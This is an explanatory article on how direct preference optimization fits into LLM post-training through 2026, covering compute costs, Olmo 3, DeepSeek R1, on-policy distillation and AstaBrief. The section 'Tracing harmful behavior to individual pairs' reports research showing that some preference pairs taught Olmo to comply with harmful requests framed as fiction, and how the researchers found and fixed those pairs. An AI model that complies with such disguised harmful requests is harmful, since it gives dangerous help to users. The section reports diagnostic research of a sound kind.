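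Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and writes eight answers. The chance that all eight are wrong is $0.95^8$, or 66%, so about two-thirds of such groups are useless. If an earlier stage raises the success rate to 20%, that chance drops to 17%. DPO could help RLVR by raising the success rate first, even if its effect on the test scores were small. The scores from each stage fit this explanation but can't confirm it, since they don't show how well RLVR would have done starting from the SFT model.

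DPO still took much less compute than reinforcement learning. For the 32B Think model, trying a full range of learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per run, so each run used at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days. Ai2 then continued the best one for 21 more days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, to produce Olmo 3.1 Think, and performance was still improving when it stopped. As with PPO in 2024, most of RLVR's time and energy went into generating answers, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*.

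DPO appears to need little compute partly because the compute used to generate its preference pairs is counted separately. The same study reports about 4.9 million GPU-hours for generating synthetic SFT and DPO data and filtering RLVR prompts, compared with roughly 1.4 million for the entire training of the 32B Think model, though the two ran on different chips.

For the Instruct models, Ai2 also used DPO to keep answers short. Ai2 added multi-turn conversations to the preference pairs and adjusted answer lengths to favor concise ones, and the models stayed concise during RLVR. In 2023, DPO had made the Tülu 2 models wordier without anyone intending it.

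### Tracing harmful behavior to individual pairs

Training on preference pairs can teach a model unintended behavior when no one has compared the two responses in each pair. In September 2026, Ai2 described a study by Goodfire, a company that researches how AI models work internally. Goodfire found that preference training had improved Olmo's general capabilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story.

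Goodfire used a method it calls predictive data debugging, which uses the preference data to estimate, before the full training run, what behaviors training will strengthen or suppress. The researchers then looked for the examples behind each predicted change. They traced part of the harmful compliance to pairs in Dolci, Ai2's public preference dataset, in which the chosen answer encouraged the model to comply and the rejected one discouraged it.

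Ai2 made many of its pairs by always preferring the larger model's response, which could produce this effect. If Qwen3 32B goes along with a harmful request framed as fiction and Qwen3 0.6B refuses, the refusal is labeled the worse answer. Razin and colleagues found a different problem, likelihood displacement, in which DPO reduced refusals even though the labels favored them. Better labels would fix the Dolci pairs but not likelihood displacement. Since Goodfire traced only part of the change to such pairs, both problems may have played a role.

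The 7B Think model's average safety score rose slightly after DPO, from 65.8 to 67.7. Either Goodfire tested a different version of Olmo, or safety declined on one type of request even though the average rose.

Goodfire also tested targeted changes to the data, aiming to reduce harmful compliance while keeping the improvements from preference training. Ai2 says the fixes did not reduce broader capabilities. That is plausible if a small number of preference pairs caused the problem, although Ai2 is describing work on its own models.

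The method also showed that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, a change nobody would have thought to test for. Safety benchmarks can only measure behaviors that someone has already imagined, so searching the training data is a useful supplement to them. Outside researchers could search Olmo's data because Ai2 publishes its preference pairs and intermediate models, which few developers do.

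### DeepSeek R1 and the specialist models of 2026

While Ai2 was adding reinforcement learning to a pipeline built around DPO, others were building theirs around reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, the standard recipe in 2024 extended the three stages of InstructGPT, as in Llama 3 (with its six rounds of SFT and DPO) and Tülu 3. He writes that large-scale reinforcement learning became the central stage with R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

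DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with GRPO, without any SFT. R1-Zero learned to reason at length, and DeepSeek used it to seed the training of R1 itself. R1 then went through four stages:

1. SFT on examples of reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.
3. SFT on the best of the model's own answers, selected by rejection sampling.
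4. A final round of reinforcement learning.

Rejection sampling supplies good answers for the model to imitate, and reinforcement learning trains the model using rewards for its own answers. None of these stages uses preference pairs the way DPO does.

The pattern changed again in 2026. Developers now train several specialist models, for example one for math and one for coding, and combine their abilities in a single model through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Lambert traces the method to MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and lists DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use it.

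Unlike in ordinary distillation, the model in training (the student) writes the answer, and the stronger model (the teacher) supplies a probability for each of the student's tokens. A typical loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{student}}}\Big[\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big].$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the student-to-teacher log-ratio is −1.6, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the log-ratio is +2.3, and training makes it less likely. A 2,000-token answer therefore yields 2,000 separate corrections, all on text the student produced, whereas a preference pair yields one comparison between two whole answers, often written by other models. Each specialist first goes through its own post-training, which can include DPO, but DPO doesn't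 combine the specialists.

The use of computing power has shifted too. Lambert shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%, while the share of post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%. These are an outsider's estimates, and those for the later quarters are especially uncertain. The post-training share would include any DPO the companies still run, but DPO takes too little computation to explain much of the increase. Lambert attributes the demand for computation to tasks that last hours or days, longer contexts, language models that grade the answers, and the monitoring of models during training.

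Lambert (2026) writes in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that within 18 months, post-training went from a fairly lightweight process to the main source of progress in frontier models. He lists six research questions he thinks deserve more attention, including how to build open training environments and how reinforcement learning scales. None is about preference losses. The closest is how to shape a model's character, which can't be checked automatically.

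### Where developers still choose DPO

DPO remains a reasonable choice when people or models can compare finished answers but no program can verify them. On October 2, 2026, Ai2 released AstaBrief, a model for its research assistant, Asta. *Open-sourcing AstaBrief, the fast report-generation model in Asta* (Wiggers, 2026) stresses that reports for scientists must stay close to the evidence and not broaden a study's conclusions. A program can check that a citation exists, but it can't easily judge whether a paragraph overstates a finding.

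Ai2 trained *AstaBrief-8B* using only SFT and offline DPO, according to the model's documentation. The 8-billion-parameter model turns a research question and supplied excerpts from the literature into a report with citations. It doesn't have to search, so each task is a single piece of writing rather than a long series of actions.

To build the preference pairs, Ai2 took real user questions and had larger models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, write two reports on each. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 then compared the reports, and Ai2 kept only the pairs on which both agreed. Ai2 reports that the judges matched human preferences 95% of the time. Earlier chat comparisons usually had agreement rates of 65% to 80%, so the reports in these pairs probably differed clearly. Both judges were also among the models that wrote the reports, so either may have favored its own work, though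 requiring them to agree reduces that risk.

Ai2 preferred reinforcement learning for another of its small models. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues (December 2026), presents a research agent with 4 billion parameters that does its own searching, sometimes with hundreds of searches for one question. They trained it with automatically generated questions and verifiers. To make the training practical, they replaced the live web with a local collection of pages, which cut the waiting time for searches in each attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8. They report the best results among open research agents on nine of ten benchmarks. AstaBrief and DR Tulu 2 both answer research questions, but only DR Tulu 2 has to learn a long sequence of actions.

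Other recent open releases show the same division, with DPO or its relatives in a supporting role or missing altogether:

- **DaisyRose-27B**, from November 2026, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B trained further by reinforcement learning on 1,200 agent tasks. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) reports a rise from 5.6% to 12.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of long tasks on a computer's command line. Training took 18 days on 144 GPUs, or about 62,000 GPU-hours. DPO for the 70B Tülu 3 model had taken about 1,200.
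- **Marin Snowball**, from October 2026, combines SFT, RLVR, model merging and final-token preference optimization, which learns from preferences between single tokens instead of whole answers. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, places it nine to fifteen months behind the best open models of similar size.
- **SmolLM3**, a small open model from 2025, was one of the few reasoning models before Olmo 3 to include preference training, as Ettinger and colleagues note.

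These few releases can't show how common DPO is, particularly among small teams that adapt existing models and publish little about it. In his course on RLHF, Lambert treats DPO as one of several interchangeable ways to optimize a model within many rounds of training. The alternatives are still hard to use for teams without a large budget. Feuer writes that open-source reinforcement learning software is immature compared with that of the leading laboratories, and that very little good training data for it is public. Teams made similar complaints about PPO in 2023. Preference pairs, by contrast, are now plentiful and free to download.
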